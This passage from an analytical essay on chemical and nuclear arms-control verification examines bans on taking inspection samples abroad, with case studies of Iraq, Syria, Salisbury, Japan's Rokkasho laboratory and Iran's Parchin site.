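
Most speakers talked about other subjects. Mani Shankar Aiyar, of the opposition Congress party, wanted India to propose a similar treaty on nuclear weapons. Rupchand Pal asked what the government had done for the victims of the Bhopal gas disaster. He also mentioned the government's power to keep inspectors out for reasons of national security, but said nothing else about inspections. Bikram Keshari Deo suggested setting up a laboratory to assess the chemicals that Indian factories make, but did not connect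 it to the OPCW.

Members did talk about the United States. Aiyar said the government had deliberately held the bill back until the Americans ratified, and he described the bargaining between Congress and the White House. G.M. Banatwalla pointed out that the US Senate claimed a right to add reservations to the Convention, and argued that India's Parliament should therefore approve any change to the treaty before it became Indian law. The house voted his amendment down. So at least some members knew the Senate had attached its own terms, but none of them mentioned Condition 18.

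The upper house had already passed the bill, and a minister may have explained the ban there. If not, the reasons have to be inferred. India has a large chemical industry with trade secrets. It also had military secrets, having declared a stockpile of chemical weapons in 1997 that it was still destroying in 2000. Impurities in a sample of an old warfare agent can reveal how the agent was made, and Patel notes that India has kept the details of its weapons programme highly confidential.

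Equal treatment may also have mattered. Banatwalla praised the Convention for treating all countries alike, unlike the treaties on nuclear weapons. A government that valued the Convention for that reason would have found it hard to explain why samples could leave India but not the United States.

### Two laboratories in India

To have an Indian sample analysed off-site, the OPCW would need two designated laboratories in India. The Defence Research and Development Establishment in Gwalior, the country's main military centre for toxicology, has held OPCW designation for many years. The Indian Institute of Chemical Technology in Hyderabad, a civilian laboratory, has also held it at times but may not hold it now.

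At the end of 2024, at most four countries besides the United States could have had a second laboratory for environmental samples. India could comply with both the treaty and its own ban only if it was one of them.

Even with two laboratories, a dispute over weapons would be awkward, because a neighbour might not accept a negative result from Gwalior. The Gwalior establishment belongs to the Defence Research and Development Organisation, which was also in charge of India's chemical weapons facilities. The neighbour might also remember that India and Pakistan jointly declared in August 1992 that neither possessed chemical weapons, five years before India declared a stockpile. In India's favour, it reported that stockpile to the OPCW and announced in March 2009 that it had destroyed all of it under inspection.

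### Did the American ban spread?

Jonathan Tucker wrote in 2001 that India and Russia had begun to copy the American exemptions. In his overview from around 2007, he wrote that India and others had copied the sample ban in particular.

Tucker was probably right about India. Its act came 22 months after the American statute, and the wording of the ban closely follows Condition 18. Section 4 also resembles the American President's power to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although it adds economic interests and mentions only weapons production facilities. Officials in the two countries could have decided independently to keep samples at home, but they would have been less likely to choose such similar words and to pair the ban with a power of refusal. The debate neither confirms nor rules out copying. When Tucker first made the claim in 2001, India had enacted its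 ban but not yet brought it into force.

Russia's ban on removing samples is at most a reported one until someone produces a Russian statute or decree that contains it. Tucker's 2001 remark is not evidence that Russian law forbids removal, because it was about American exemptions in general, which include the President's power of refusal as well as the sample ban.

Pakistan is a useful test of whether other countries followed India, because it had good reason to watch what India did. During the Lok Sabha debate, Ramdas Athawale asked whether Pakistan had passed a similar law and, if not, why India was in such a hurry. Pakistan had its own law eight weeks later, but the Government of Pakistan's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Ordinance, 2000* (2000) contains no ban on removing samples. Once the National Authority has authorised an inspection, the inspectors have the rights that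 the Verification Annex gives them, and the samples they carry are inviolable and free of customs duty.

Pakistan later restricted the taking of samples. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention (Implementation) Rules, 2010* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2010), inspectors may take samples "with the concurrence of" the Director-General of Pakistan's National Authority. The host keeps a portion of each sample and can attend any analysis at the plant, as the treaty provides. The rules do not prevent samples from leaving the country.

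Requiring consent for sampling could hinder inspections more than banning the removal of samples. Inspectors in India can still test a sample with their portable instrument, but if a Pakistani official withheld consent, inspectors there would have nothing to test. If the Director-General routinely consents, the requirement is a formality, and Pakistan allows more than India or the United States. If he can refuse at will, the requirement conflicts with the inspectors' right to have samples taken at their request.

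The OPCW's online compendium of national legislation has entries for 57 of its 193 members. Neither India nor Russia is among them, so the obvious place to look for copies of the American ban lacks India's, the one well-documented copy. The compendium also lists laws by title, and a title would rarely reveal a rule like India's, which is one sentence in an act of more than 50 sections. Other members could well have bans too, but the documented ones are those of the United States and India, and Tucker's "others" remain unnamed.

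Smithson's prediction has come true only in part. At least one large country seems to have followed the American example, but there is no sign of a general move to ban taking samples abroad. Her warning about challenge inspections went untested in the treaty's first 25 years, and Patel describes India as firmly opposed to launching any.

### The same ban in a country with no laboratory

The same ban would restrict sample analysis much more in most other countries than in the United States. At the end of 2024, at least 168 of the OPCW's 193 members had no designated laboratory for environmental samples, and at least 188 had fewer than two. In any of those 188, a ban on removing samples would rule out off-site analysis under the treaty's rules.

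If inspectors found a doubtful trace at a plant in a country with no designated laboratory, they would be unable to resolve it, as in the United States after one of its laboratories lost its designation, but with little prospect of a second laboratory qualifying later. Any sealed portions they left behind would stay with the government under suspicion.

The OPCW could try sending chemists from two designated laboratories to analyse the sample in the host country, using better instruments while the host watches. That would make up for some of what is lost when samples can't leave the country. But the host would have to accept the extra equipment, and a full set of instruments is far harder to move than the portable set. It's also doubtful whether analysis in a borrowed room counts as analysis at a designated laboratory.

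The host could build its own laboratories, but this would take years, and a small country with only a few chemical plants has little reason to pay for one, let alone two.

Such a ban would protect a weapons programme as well as a company's trade secrets. A government that made an agent that was not in the portable instrument's library could let inspectors sample freely, confident that nobody with better equipment would analyse the material. In the United States, a designated laboratory might still find the agent, even if the accusers distrusted the result.

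The ban is also harder to defend legally in a country with no laboratories of its own, because the American argument that the ban does not defeat the treaty's purpose depends on having two at home.

A ban like India's would do little harm in ordinary years, because routine inspections almost never lead to off-site analysis. A country that had suffered a chemical attack would want its samples tested abroad, and the ban probably wouldn't prevent that. India's wording covers only samples that inspectors draw, so the country could collect its own, as Ukraine did in 2024. The ban would matter most when the inspected country was itself accused.

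## Iraq, Syria and Salisbury: what analysis abroad added

In the 1990s, Iraq was accused of breaking its disarmament obligations, and for more than three months it refused to let inspectors take evidence abroad. Iraq had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its obligations came from the UN Security Council. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the Council had ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked whether Iraq complied, and sent missile parts and warhead fragments to foreign laboratories. Investigators later also sent samples from Syria and from the English city of Salisbury to laboratories abroad.

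### The missile engines Iraq would not release

Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles. It said it had secretly destroyed 85 of them in July and October 1991, although the Security Council had required international supervision. If that was untrue, Iraq might still have had some of them. The evidence was buried scrap. According to Acamedia's *Iraq Threatens To Ban Weapons Inspections*, a digest of press reports, analysts were to establish whether the parts came from working Soviet-made missiles and whether Iraq had first removed critical components it couldn't make itself.

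UNSCOM (1997) reported that digging began on 6 November 1996. Its experts and their Iraqi counterparts filmed and photographed every item and made a first assessment together. By 14 November about half of the remains were at UNSCOM's centre in Baghdad, where staff were preparing them for removal. Then an Iraqi general, Amer Rashid, told the chief inspector that nothing could leave the country.

Iraq suggested doing the laboratory work inside the country. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, replied that Iraq lacked the facilities, and he offered to share the results of the foreign analysis. Iraq said it feared the results would be forged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad Objects to Testing Missile Parts*.

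On 30 December the UN Security Council deplored Iraq's refusal to release "approximately 130 missile engines" and affirmed that Iraq was required to release them (*Statement by the President of the Security Council*, 1996). The Council was willing to support either analysis abroad or a visit to Iraq by international experts, whichever UNSCOM chose.

Iraq held out until 23 February 1997, when Ekéus reached a deal in Baghdad with Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister. Aziz had wanted Iraqis to take part in the analysis. Ekéus refused but agreed to some safeguards, set out in a joint statement sent to the Security Council in *Letter dated 24 February 1997 from the Deputy Executive Chairman* (Duelfer, 1997). UNSCOM would examine some components in Iraq before removing them, pass on findings as they became available, and consult Iraq before publishing its conclusions. Together with the photographs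 from the dig, these terms gave Iraq some means of challenging a forged result.

The engines went to laboratories in the United States and France in early March, and Russia later provided facilities too. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997) records that by October the analysts had identified engines from 83 of the 85 missiles. UNSCOM could then account for 817 of the 819 imported missiles. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, still considered the records for two missiles incomplete.

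The foreign analysis largely confirmed Iraq's account of these missiles, so Iraq had delayed a result in its own favour. Iraq was less convincing on other subjects. At a site where it claimed to have destroyed engine components it had made itself, inspectors dug up only 10 to 15 percent of the declared quantity.

Some of this work may not have needed to happen abroad. UNSCOM identified some destroyed missiles by a numbered engine component, and inspectors could have read the number in Iraq. Telling a Soviet engine from an Iraqi copy was more likely to need a specialised laboratory.

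### Three laboratories and the VX fragments

A second dispute, in 1998, concerned the nerve agent VX. Iraq had admitted making VX but denied loading it into weapons. It had blown up 45 special missile warheads and buried the remains in the desert. It said 25 had held biological agents and 20 a mixture of alcohols. Traces of VX on the fragments would contradict that account.

A US Army laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, tested samples from 46 fragments and found chemicals that VX leaves when it breaks down. Inter Press Service (1998) reported that 11 fragments were affected. Iraq claimed that American scientists had fabricated the evidence, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq And UNSCOM Wait for Final VX Verdict* (1998). In 1997 an American laboratory had found traces of VX at a production plant and a dump site that Iraq had declared, and Iraq accepted those results because they supported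 its own account. UNSCOM later said that the same laboratory did both sets of tests.

UNSCOM ordered further tests in the United States, France and Switzerland. The findings appear in an expert report attached to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998).

| Tests | Fragments | Traces of nerve agent | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first set | 46 | VX breakdown products in some samples | None of the unidentified compounds in the later sets |
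| United States, second set | 43 | None | Decontaminant breakdown products in five samples; unidentified compounds in many |
| France | From a group of 40 | A nerve agent breakdown product in one sample | Decontaminant breakdown products; the same unidentified compounds |
| Switzerland | From a group of 40 | None | Decontaminant breakdown products; the same unidentified compounds |

The French chemists warned that their one positive finding could have come from a product such as a detergent. The Americans knew of no commercial product that contained the chemical. The French also withdrew two earlier findings that they couldn't confirm.

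The later tests did not strictly repeat the first, because the laboratories examined different fragments, but chance alone is still a poor explanation for the different results. If 11 of the first 46 fragments carried traces, and the next 43 were contaminated independently at the same rate, the probability of finding nothing on any of those 43 would be (35/46)<sup>43</sup>, or less than 1 in 100,000. Fragments from one warhead aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but something other than luck probably differed between the two sets.

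The first set may have been contaminated, although the American laboratory had reviewed its work and found no sign of this. The fragments may also have had different histories, for instance because someone had cleaned some of them. The unidentified compounds favour this second explanation, since they turned up in many of the later samples but in none of the first set. Twenty-one experts from seven countries, including Russia and China, discussed the results in New York that October. They unanimously accepted all the data as valid but found "no obvious explanation" for the difference. They recommended that UNSCOM first ask Iraq where the fragments had come from and what had happened to them.

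The foreign laboratories therefore didn't confirm the VX finding, but they did find residue of a decontaminant, which the second American set had also contained. This residue conflicted with Iraq's claim that these warheads had held only alcohols, and Iraq couldn't blame the finding on American scientists alone. The French experts suggested that someone might have used the decontaminant on biological weapons. UNSCOM pointed out that the fragments came from the burial site for chemical warheads, and that Iraq had declared different substances for biological decontamination.

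UNSCOM could have learned more by sending portions of each original sample to all three laboratories. Conflicting results would then have pointed to an error in the analysis. The laboratories instead tested different fragments, so nobody could tell whether conflicting results came from analytical errors or from real differences between the fragments.

The dispute also shows that a laboratory abroad may not be neutral. The Aberdeen laboratory belonged to the army of a country that had fought Iraq seven years earlier. UNSCOM's own laboratory in Baghdad also drew suspicion. It held a tiny amount of VX for testing, and Russian officials suggested that inspectors might have used the VX to fabricate evidence, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

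### Ghouta, August 2013

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta area of Damascus. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization, was already in the city to investigate earlier allegations. The government agreed to give the team access, and the opposition groups that held the area made separate arrangements with the team.

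The team had two hours in the suburb of Moadamiyah on 26 August, after a sniper had fired on its convoy. On 28 and 29 August it spent five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma. It collected 30 environmental samples, such as soil, metal fragments and wipes from floors, as well as blood from 34 survivors, urine from 15 of them and hair from three of them.

United Nations (2013) described the chain of custody. At least one inspector kept hold of the samples until they reached the team's office, where staff sealed and packed them. On 31 August the team handed them to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport while Syrian representatives watched. Two designated laboratories then analysed the environmental samples, and two others analysed the blood. In the United Nations' *Final report* (2013) on all its work in Syria, the team thanked laboratories in Finland, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland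 and the Netherlands. None was in the United States or Russia, which took opposing positions on the war.

The results came out on 16 September, 21 days after the team collected the first sample and 16 days after the handover. One laboratory found intact sarin in 10 of the 30 environmental samples. The other found it in 17, including the same 10. The first laboratory found chemicals related to sarin in the remaining seven, so the results didn't really conflict. The second laboratory may have used a more sensitive method, or the sarin may have been unevenly spread.

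All 17 of those samples came from Zamalka and Ein Tarma. In Moadamiyah, neither laboratory found intact sarin in any of the 13 samples. One reported related chemicals in two samples and the other in four, and they agreed on only one. The blood results were much clearer. Of the 15 people tested in Moadamiyah, one laboratory found signs of sarin exposure in 14 and the other in all 15. Across all 34 blood samples, the laboratories counted 29 and 31 positives and disagreed on two people.

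The OPCW had also sent the environmental laboratories untreated soil and soil to which it had added a known chemical. Both laboratories found the chemical in the treated soil and reported nothing in the untreated soil, which is good evidence that they could correctly identify what the samples contained.

The samples are weaker evidence about what had happened at the sites before the inspectors arrived, and the team said so. People had walked through the impact areas and moved fragments. While inspectors were working in Zamalka and Ein Tarma, people arrived carrying other suspected munitions, which the team took as a sign that someone was moving evidence and "possibly" manipulating it. An opposition commander was responsible for the team's security, and the team chose its patients from survivors put forward by local doctors. Sealing the samples perfectly can't correct for any of this. But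 staging sarin exposure in the blood of some 30 people would be much harder than moving a piece of a rocket.

Russia called the UN report "one-sided", according to The Moscow Times' *UN Says Chemical Arms Report on Syria Attack 'Indisputable'* (2013), and a UN spokesman replied that the findings were beyond dispute. But the team's task was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, and it didn't name who had fired the rockets. Governments kept arguing about who was responsible after foreign laboratories had largely settled the chemistry.

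### Douma, April 2018

Syria had joined the Convention by the time of an alleged attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, and the OPCW sent its own fact-finding mission. The whole team had reached Damascus by 15 April, according to the OPCW (2018), but unexploded ordnance and other dangers kept it from reaching a site in Douma until 21 April, two weeks after the alleged attack.

Because of the delay, the American ambassador to the OPCW said he was worried that Russians had visited the site and might have tampered with it, which Russia denied. The complaint about custody at Ghouta had come from the opposing side, but it also concerned the period before anyone had sealed a sample.

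The mission collected more than 100 environmental samples, and designated laboratories analysed the ones it considered most important. The OPCW published an interim report on 6 July, 76 days after the first visit. The laboratories had found various chlorinated organic chemicals, but no nerve agents or their residues. In March 2019 the mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical probably contained chlorine.

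Chlorine use is harder to establish than sarin use because the gas disperses quickly and many of the compounds it leaves behind can also have ordinary sources. Russia and Syria rejected the conclusion, and two former OPCW inspectors disputed it. Much of the argument was about how to interpret the evidence, including how the gas cylinders had reached the places where inspectors found them. Sending samples to better laboratories gave the mission firmer data, but the data still allowed more than one explanation.

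### Salisbury, March 2018

In the Salisbury case, the host state, Britain, wanted samples to be taken abroad. On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, his daughter Yulia, and a police officer, Nick Bailey. Chemists at Porton Down, the British government's defence laboratory, identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Britain then asked the OPCW to check the identification.

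An OPCW team worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) describes two checks. The team asked for portions of samples that the British had already taken, which let foreign laboratories see whether Porton Down had analysed them correctly. It also collected its own samples from places that might still be contaminated, and drew blood from all three patients after checking their identity against official photographs. These samples guarded against the possibility that the British had handed over material unrelated to the attack.

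The samples went to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands and on to four designated laboratories. Two tested blood and two tested environmental samples, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). On 12 April, 20 days after the visit ended, the OPCW announced that the results confirmed the British identification and that the agent was very pure. The public summary left out the chemical's name and structure, but the OPCW put both in a classified report that every member, including Russia, could read.

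Britain gained a result that didn't depend on trusting Porton Down, which belongs to the government making the accusation. The UK government's *OPCW Executive Council meeting* records its representative telling the council on 18 April that all four laboratories had found the agent. Governments that doubted Britain now had to explain why several foreign laboratories had reached the same answer.

The benefit of foreign analysis was limited. More than 20 countries had expelled Russian diplomats in late March, before the OPCW had any results to publish, so Britain's closest allies didn't need convincing. The analysis mattered more for governments that hadn't taken a side. It also didn't identify the attacker. Britain argued that the nerve agent's purity suggested a highly sophisticated laboratory, but the OPCW named no source in its summary. The British authorities had also controlled the contaminated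 sites for more than two weeks before the inspectors arrived, so a determined sceptic could still doubt the evidence.

Sending the samples abroad also had a drawback. Before the Council met, Russia publicly named one of the designated laboratories, the Swiss one at Spiez, which Arms Control Law calls unprecedented. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating agent that Western countries had once possessed. The OPCW explained that its own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ in a control sample to test the analysts. The control had worked as intended, but the leak let Russia present the finding as evidence against Britain.

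That summer two more people fell ill in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died on 8 July (McLeish, *The Skripal case*). Britain again asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW (2018) reported that designated laboratories had found the same chemical as in Salisbury, this time at a concentration of 97 to 98 percent, and had identified some of the impurities. Because the earlier samples had gone through the same system, the OPCW could link the two poisonings without relying on Britain's word.

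### What inspectors lose when samples stay

The most obvious loss when samples cannot leave the country is independent replication. In samples from Ghouta, a second laboratory found intact sarin in seven where the first had found only related chemicals, and two laboratories agreed on 32 of 34 blood samples. The VX dispute shows that a second laboratory replicates a result only if it tests the same material. A host state that keeps every sample at home can still allow replication, but only by its own laboratories or by foreigners who bring their equipment.

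A ban may also keep inspectors from using methods that the host country doesn't have. Ekéus gave access to such methods as his reason for taking the missile engines out of Iraq.

A third loss is the chance to keep testing samples after the first report. When the UN reported on Ghouta, one of the laboratories hadn't yet finished its urine tests, but the samples were safely outside Syria. Chemists can also use a portion stored abroad to recheck an old result when a new case comes up or a better method appears. If the only portions are in the host state, a government that dislikes the first result can let them spoil or refuse to open the store.

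Analysis abroad can also make results more credible, which matters to an innocent host as much as to its accusers. UNSCOM would have had little reason to accept an Iraqi laboratory's claim to have identified engines from 83 of 85 missiles. Because laboratories in other countries made the finding, UNSCOM could reduce its list of missing missiles to two. Iraq's objection to the Aberdeen laboratory shows that the choice of country matters too, since a host is unlikely to accept bad news from an adversary's army.

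### Two laboratories that each err 2 percent of the time

**Illustration.** Suppose that each of two laboratories gives the wrong answer in 2 percent of cases, and that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. The chance that both err on the same sample is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percent.

That is 1 case in 2,500, compared with 1 in 50 for a single laboratory. The laboratories will disagree more often than that. One will be right and the other wrong in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92 percent of cases, or about 1 in 25, and the inspectors will then want a third opinion. (The two laboratories that tested the Ghouta blood disagreed on about 6 percent of samples, though with only 34 samples that figure is very uncertain.)

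The calculation assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent. Laboratories run by one government might train their chemists together, buy the same reagents and use the same reference data. If the second laboratory therefore repeats 30 percent of the first one's mistakes, both err in 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6 percent of cases. That is 15 times the rate for independent errors, but still lower than the 2 percent for one laboratory.

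Deliberate interference is worse. Suppose the laboratories' honest errors are independent, but in 1 case in 100 the government orders both to report a false result. The chance that both are wrong rises to

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0004) = 0.0104, or about 1.04 percent.

That is 26 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the government's orders, so improving the chemistry would hardly reduce it. A government is also most likely to interfere when the result could expose a serious violation, so the risk could be much higher than the average of 1 in 100 in the cases inspectors care about most.

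Even two independent laboratories can't detect a problem that arose before the sample reached them. If someone switched the sample or planted the fragment it came from, both laboratories will correctly report what is in the vial, and their agreement will make the false conclusion look stronger.

A second laboratory inside the host state would therefore make up for much of the lost replication, because it would catch most honest mistakes. It would do this better if it were private or belonged to a university, with its own staff and methods, than if it shared a ministry with the first. It would fill a gap in methods only if it had equipment that the first laboratory lacked. It could also keep portions of the samples for later tests, but inspectors would need their own seals on the store and a right to return.

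Repeating an analysis in a second laboratory in the same country would do least to convince third countries. In 2018 Britain could have asked another British laboratory to repeat Porton Down's analysis, and the result might well have been as accurate as those from laboratories abroad. But a government that suspected Britain of inventing the case would have had no more reason to accept the second British result than the first.

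## Nuclear samples: a laboratory inside Japan and host-collected samples in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. At a nuclear plant in northern Japan, its inspectors analyse samples in a laboratory that they run jointly with the Japanese authorities, so a laboratory in the host state doesn't have to belong to the host. In Iran in 2015, the IAEA had its own laboratories abroad, but Iranians collected the samples.

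### The usual route to Austria

The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Inspectors can take two kinds of sample. Nuclear material samples are small amounts of uranium, plutonium or dissolved reactor fuel, which chemists use to check the quantities a country declares. Swipe samples are cloths wiped over a surface to pick up invisible particles, which can reveal work the country hasn't declared.

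IAEA (2012) described two laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, one that received about 600 nuclear material samples a year and one that received more than 400 swipes. The uranium or plutonium on a swipe can weigh as little as the DNA in a single human cell. Seibersdorf screened every swipe first, then split the analysis with a network of 18 other laboratories in nine member states. The containers had bar codes, so the chemists didn't know which country a sample came from.

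According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), the practice of sending samples to outside laboratories began partly with the commercial customers of a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to recover the plutonium and uranium. The IAEA first inspected such a plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State, where its inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied down the readings. The plant's customers had contracts that guaranteed how much material they would get back, and their agents began sending diluted samples to independent laboratories. The IAEA later did the same.

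### Why the IAEA wanted a laboratory at Rokkasho

In the 1980s Japan decided to build a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the north, that could handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year. The IAEA had never inspected a plant close to that size. Japan's existing plant at Tokai handled about 100 tonnes a year, and a German one at Karlsruhe about 30. From 1988 to 1992 more than 50 experts from five countries and two international bodies discussed how to inspect such a large plant, and Japan paid most of the cost of the talks. The experts recommended a laboratory at the plant, to reduce shipping costs and get results sooner.

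Speed was important because plutonium would flow through the plant continuously. Inspectors planned to check the material in process about every ten days, and a slow result would leave more time for someone to remove plutonium unnoticed. Working on-site also let chemists handle larger samples than the dried ones sent to Austria and return the waste to the plant, and it reduced the operator's paperwork.

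Sovereignty wasn't among the stated reasons, and Japan hadn't banned the removal of samples. Earlier work at Tokai had produced a way to fix samples on resin beads so that they could be sent to the IAEA's distant laboratories. But Ehinger and Johnson write that Japan's national authority was strong and influenced every aspect of the inspection system, which may help explain why the laboratory became a joint one.

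The laboratory is inside one of the plant's buildings, according to *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* (2004). The plant belongs to a company, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited. Chemists from the Nuclear Material Control Center, which does this work for the Japanese state, measure samples there together with IAEA staff. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority says the joint operation began in 2005.

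### Guarding samples in the operator's building

Spent fuel solution is too radioactive for inspectors to sample by hand, so they rely on the operator's machinery. An empty vial travels through a pneumatic tube at 20 metres a second to one of 23 sampling benches. A needle there pierces the vial, and the vacuum inside draws in liquid from the chosen tank. The vial then returns through the tube to the laboratory.

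The IAEA put its own detectors along the tubes. They track each vial in both directions and record how long each trip takes, so a stop to swap the contents should show up as a delay. The system also gives inspectors some assurance that the liquid came from the right tank.

In a shared laboratory, inspectors have to control the measuring equipment and software as well as the samples. Ehinger and Johnson list protections including seals, enclosures that reveal tampering, encrypted data, and sealed reference materials. An outside party should also test each shared system for weaknesses. Neither the operator nor the state should normally see the IAEA's result before the operator declares its own, because an operator that was missing plutonium could otherwise adjust its declaration to match.

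Inspectors also need to control how chemists prepare the samples. At Karlsruhe the IAEA found that the operator filtered samples before analysis, which removed undissolved bits of fuel that could contain plutonium. The quantities were very small, and Ehinger and Johnson don't suggest that anyone meant to deceive. But the measurement was incomplete even though the sample was authentic and the instrument worked.

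These protections are also meant to stop the state from using what it knows about the shared equipment to help the operator cheat. They were expensive at Rokkasho because most of the systems were designed with little protection and the IAEA had to add it later. The IAEA gave up plans to share the operator's system for measuring waste drums because proving the system trustworthy would have cost too much. Ehinger and Johnson concluded that the operator, the state and the IAEA should each have their own instruments wherever possible.

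### What the laboratory cost, and how little the plant has used it

Ehinger and Johnson warn that the costs of building and running a joint laboratory "can be extensive", but they give no figure. The Nuclear Material Control Center's *Human and Financial Resources* lists the center's annual budget as 30 million dollars. That pays for 160 staff, including 40 chemical analysts in two laboratories, so Japan's share of the cost of running the Rokkasho laboratory must be well below 30 million. The budget doesn't include the IAEA's share, and it is little guide to the cost of construction.

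The laboratory has yet to show that it can keep up with a full-sized plant, because the plant has not opened. In 2012 it analysed around 80 samples a year, less than a quarter of the 350 that the IAEA expected it to handle once the plant was fully running. By May 2026 the company had postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The deadline was then the end of March 2027. The local governor said the company would definitely miss it, but the national government was keeping to the date. Even on that schedule, reprocessing would start only in the second half of the fiscal year that begins in April 2027, according to International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025).

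If the laboratory failed while the plant was running, the inspectors would have no easy alternative. Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai (2023), who all work for the plant's operator, consider it impractical to ship so many samples elsewhere. In *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, they propose that the IAEA and the Japanese government use the operator's own laboratory instead. They acknowledge that inspectors would then need new ways to authenticate both the samples and the analysis. The failure of a laboratory built to reduce shipping could therefore leave the IAEA dependent on the company it is inspecting.

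The laboratory analyses nuclear material from the plant, but swipes still go to Seibersdorf in Austria. That is probably sensible on technical grounds too, because it would be hard to look for a few stray particles in a building next to tonnes of dissolved fuel. According to *Continuous Analytical Performances Monitoring at the On Site Laboratory* (2014), the laboratory has taken part in more proficiency tests and comparisons with other laboratories since 2008, which let outsiders check its accuracy.

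### Parchin, September 2015

Parchin is a military complex near Tehran. According to Reuters' *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site*, Western intelligence suggested that Iran had carried out tests there more than a decade earlier that were relevant to detonating a nuclear bomb. Iran said the intelligence was fabricated. In July 2015, the month it reached a nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran agreed with the IAEA on a plan to settle questions about its past work. The terms for sampling at Parchin were confidential.

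In August the Associated Press reported on those terms, and critics said the IAEA was letting Iran inspect itself. The IAEA's director general denied this in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin* (Amano, 2015). He said the arrangements were technically sound and that he was legally obliged to keep them confidential, as he was for hundreds of similar arrangements with other countries.

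Iranian technicians took the swipes at Parchin in September. *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (Erdbrink and Sanger, 2015) reports that the IAEA monitored the sampling with video, still cameras and GPS tracking. Western diplomats had told Reuters that IAEA experts would be there to oversee the work, but Iran's envoy to the agency said afterwards that Iran had let no inspector in to take samples or supervise, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* also describes inspectors directing the work without being there.

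It matters whether inspectors were present, because some defenders of the procedure assumed they would be. SIPRI (2016), a peace research institute in Stockholm, called host collection unusual but "by no means technically compromising" if inspectors were physically present. A defence published by the Arms Control Association, an American group, likewise described Iranian technicians working under inspectors' direct supervision. It added that Iran had a reason to want its own people to handle the sampling cloths, because inspectors can carry traces of nuclear material on their clothes from earlier visits to other countries. That risk is real, but the IAEA already trains its inspectors to avoid such contamination, so the risk doesn't explain why they couldn't watch from inside the room.

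Amano said the IAEA could confirm "the integrity of the sampling process and the authenticity of the samples", according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Confirms Integrity of Iran's Parchin Sampling Process* (2015). Cameras and GPS could support part of that claim by showing that a technician wiped the right spot with a cloth and sealed the cloth in a bag. They would less reliably catch a technician who barely touched the surface or did something just out of view.

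Neither cameras nor inspectors could show what had been on the walls years before. On 20 September Amano and his deputy became the first IAEA officials to enter the building, which the agency had previously been able to watch only by satellite. They found it empty, with signs of recent renovation, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA accesses Iranian site* (2015).

The IAEA reported the results in its final assessment that December. The samples contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be chemically processed. The IAEA considered two particles too few to indicate that nuclear material had been used at the site. It also said that Iran's activities there since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

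The two particles could be stray contamination or all that was left after a thorough cleaning. They count slightly against the idea that Iran handed over clean cloths from somewhere else, because an official faking the samples would presumably have made sure the cloths contained no uranium. According to the defence published by the Arms Control Association, all three or four laboratories testing the samples also had to agree before the IAEA accepted a finding. This requirement protects against mistakes in the analysis, but not against a technician wiping the wrong surface.

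### Who collects the sample and who keeps it

The host controlled something different in each case.

| Case | Who collects the sample | Who analyses it | May it leave the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical inspection under the treaty's rules | Host or plant staff, while inspectors watch | Inspectors at the site, then foreign laboratories if needed | Yes |
| Chemical inspection in the United States or India | Usually host or plant staff, while inspectors watch | Inspectors at the site, then laboratories in the host state | No |
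| Rokkasho | The operator's machinery, which IAEA detectors track | IAEA and Japanese chemists at the plant | Yes |
| Parchin | Iranian technicians, whom the IAEA monitors remotely | The IAEA and its partner laboratories | Yes |

Host collection is ordinary in chemical inspections. What made Parchin unusual was that inspectors apparently weren't there to see it.

A ban on removing samples is easier for inspectors to work around than host control of collection, which can keep the evidence from ever reaching a laboratory. If inspectors watched the sampling and sealed the vial, the evidence exists, and they can still get it analysed, provided the host lets them bring a good, trustworthy laboratory to the sample. If the host controls both collection and removal, inspectors have little independent evidence.

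### What a resident laboratory needs

A laboratory in the host state first needs instruments that the inspectors own and control, including the software, if it is to replace analysis abroad. Under a removal ban, inspectors might not be able to take these instruments back out of the country. Traces of a sample can stay inside an instrument, so a strict host could insist on keeping any part that had touched the sample. Inspectors then couldn't take a suspect instrument home to check it for tampering.

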